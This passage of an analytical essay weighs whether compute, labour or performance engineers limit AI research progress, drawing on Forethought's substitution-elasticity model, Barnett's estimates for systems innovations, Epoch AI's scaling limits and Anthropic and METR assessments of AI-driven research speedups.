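Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, disputes that computing power would hold back research soon. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a self-described rough research note about AI systems that automate AI research, a much larger change than hiring more engineers. It uses a standard economic formula:

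Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is labour. The parameter α sets the weight of each input, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, which is measured by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and computing power is fixed, the pace can't exceed a certain ceiling however much labour a laboratory adds.

The ceilings below come from Forethought, and the last column uses the same formula for a doubling of labour. Both columns assume equal weights and fixed computing power.

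| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace, with unlimited labour | Pace with twice the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 1.37 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 1.40 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | 1.41 |

Those who doubt that AI will cause an explosion in research rely on values of ρ from other industries. In one estimate for American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4. If the same value applied to AI research, the research could go at most about six times as fast as it does now.

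Forethought gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero. The estimates from manufacturing cover small changes in the number of workers, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also don't account for workers becoming smarter or faster. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Finally, researchers need experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.

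A critic could reply that only experiments near the size of the best models count, since those get more expensive as the models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell greatly over the previous decade, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, although the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for some of the loss. Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

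The dispute hardly matters to a laboratory that wants more performance engineers. Doubling the labour raises the pace of progress by 33% with the most pessimistic value in the table and by 41% with the most optimistic. Hiring another 100 specialists would fall far short of doubling a laboratory's total research labour.

Engineers' skill may matter more than how many there are. In a survey mentioned by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the question wasn't about performance engineers, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's pay range for GPU performance work, where the highest salary is three times the lowest. Hiring one of the few hundred leading specialists could help a laboratory more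 than hiring several ordinary engineers.

### Improvements that needed almost no computation

Extra performance engineers would soon be waiting for chips too if improving a training system required as much computation as other research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found it negligible for nine of them.

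Eight of the nine are systems work, and the ninth is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into tokens. The last column gives the speed of the test hardware as an equivalent number of A100s, converted from Barnett's figures.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Test hardware, in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | 2014 | Gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs | less than 1 |
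| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides data that every chip would otherwise hold in full | 160 |
| ZeRO-Offload | 2021 | Moves some of that data and work to ordinary processors | 51 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Combines pipeline, tensor and data parallelism | 1,536 |
| Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation | 2022 | Saves memory by splitting more of each layer and recomputing some results | 1,120 |
| Breadth-first pipeline parallelism | 2022 | Reorders the work in a pipeline | 26 |
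| Fully sharded data parallelism | 2023 | Spreads the parameters over the chips and gathers them when needed | 256 |
| Zero-bubble pipeline parallelism | 2023 | Fills idle time with postponed parts of the backward pass | 16 |

These techniques needed so little computation because they leave the mathematics of the model unchanged. Engineers only have to run a few training steps, check that the results agree and measure the speed. A new learning method, by contrast, may take a long training run to evaluate, because nobody knows whether it will improve the model.

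But engineers still need many chips for a short time. Two of the eight required hardware equivalent to more than 1,000 A100s. Renting 1,536 chips for a day at $2 an hour each costs about $74,000, a small expense for a leading laboratory but more than most university groups could afford. As AMD found, an engineer can't do this kind of work without access to a large cluster, even if the work takes little total computation.

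Low-precision training changes the numbers the model learns from. The 8-bit training method in Barnett's list took about 10²³ FLOP to develop, more than a hundred times as much as FlashAttention, which gives the same result as plain attention.

Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, so he misses failed attempts and anything that laboratories kept private. He also doesn't measure how much each innovation helped. We therefore can't use his count of eight out of 36 innovations to work out what share of progress came from systems engineering. But the eight do show that more performance engineers could find many improvements without taking much computation away from other research.

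### The limits that forecasters name

Epoch AI examined four limits on the growth of training runs: electric power, the supply of chips, data and latency. Latency is a limit because each training step takes a minimum time, however many chips share the work. Data must pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips must exchange results before the next step begins.

This list does not include performance engineers, but they can ease three of its four limits. They can raise MFU, which lets a laboratory do the same training with fewer chips and usually less electricity. They can also speed up communication, which shortens the minimum time per step. They can do little about the fourth limit, a lack of data, which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described as the limit for some purposes.

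Cunningham and colleagues consider a longer list of inputs to AI research as a whole: human labour, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They treat labour as a single quantity, so their list would not distinguish a shortage of kernel writers from a shortage of people with research ideas.

Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is also a limit to how many workers a laboratory can divide research among. If two teams independently discover the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers have to share results, avoid duplicating work and fit their contributions together.

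Trammell suggests that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work, which he calls parallelisation technology. He gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, it doesn't slow research. If it improves more slowly, research may still accelerate without limit, but later. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automation could make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

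The argument is about enormous numbers of AI researchers, but it also applies to ordinary hiring. Twelve engineers can work on twelve kernels at once, but if they are all looking for the cause of one rare crash, they may spend much of their time repeating each other's tests, especially if each test needs the whole cluster. Extra staff should therefore help more with writing and tuning kernels than with preparing a single very large run.

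Performance engineers may be missing from these lists because they don't limit progress, or because nobody can measure whether they do. A forecast to 2030 can reasonably leave them out. Long-range forecasts deal with growth by factors of thousands, which a utilisation gain of at most a factor of 2.5 hardly changes, and higher pay can increase the number of engineers within a few years.

Public data don't show how many performance engineers each laboratory has, let alone how long projects wait for them, which better explains why studies of the present leave these engineers out. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to separate engineers from researchers. The fact that forecasters don't mention a shortage is reasonable evidence that it won't stop AI progress, but weak evidence that it isn't delaying some laboratories by a few months.

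Cunningham and colleagues also propose an inexpensive survey in which laboratories would ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Adding a question about twice the performance engineers would give a more direct estimate than any of the calculations above. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who see where work is held up.

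### Has extra AI labour sped up research?

AI systems now do some of the work of engineers, so the past two years are a rough test of what happens when laboratories get much more engineering labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for an earlier system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times.

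Research as a whole has sped up much less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. It also says the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

Anthropic says outside testing supported this assessment. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One of its five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest, much like DAWNBench, in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. METR received no payment, but it calls the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

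AI could have had an effect without causing a sustained doubling. In Forethought's formula, with labour and computing power weighted equally, quadrupling labour makes research only 1.6 to 2 times as fast for ρ between −1 and 0. Even if the staff's fourfold estimate were right, Anthropic should therefore expect at most about a doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues use similar figures to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. The threshold comes from three numbers multiplied together:

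return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(effective compute) > 1

They estimate the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The third is the 6.5 mentioned earlier. The gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Claude gained 16 points over the period covered by the fourfold productivity estimate, which implies a productivity gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. The lower estimates in METR's survey would give only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues stress that these values are very uncertain and that the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

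More AI labour also uses more computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running agents are unavailable for experiments, so engineers who reduce the computing power agents need leave more for research.

Anthropic's merged code increased eightfold while its pace of development less than doubled. This suggests that writing code was not the main limit on its research, although lines of code are a crude measure of useful work. Hiring another hundred performance engineers would add far less labour than AI already has. They could still make a large difference if they removed a particular obstacle, such as the compiler bug that was blocking a launch when Anthropic's new hire arrived in 2024.
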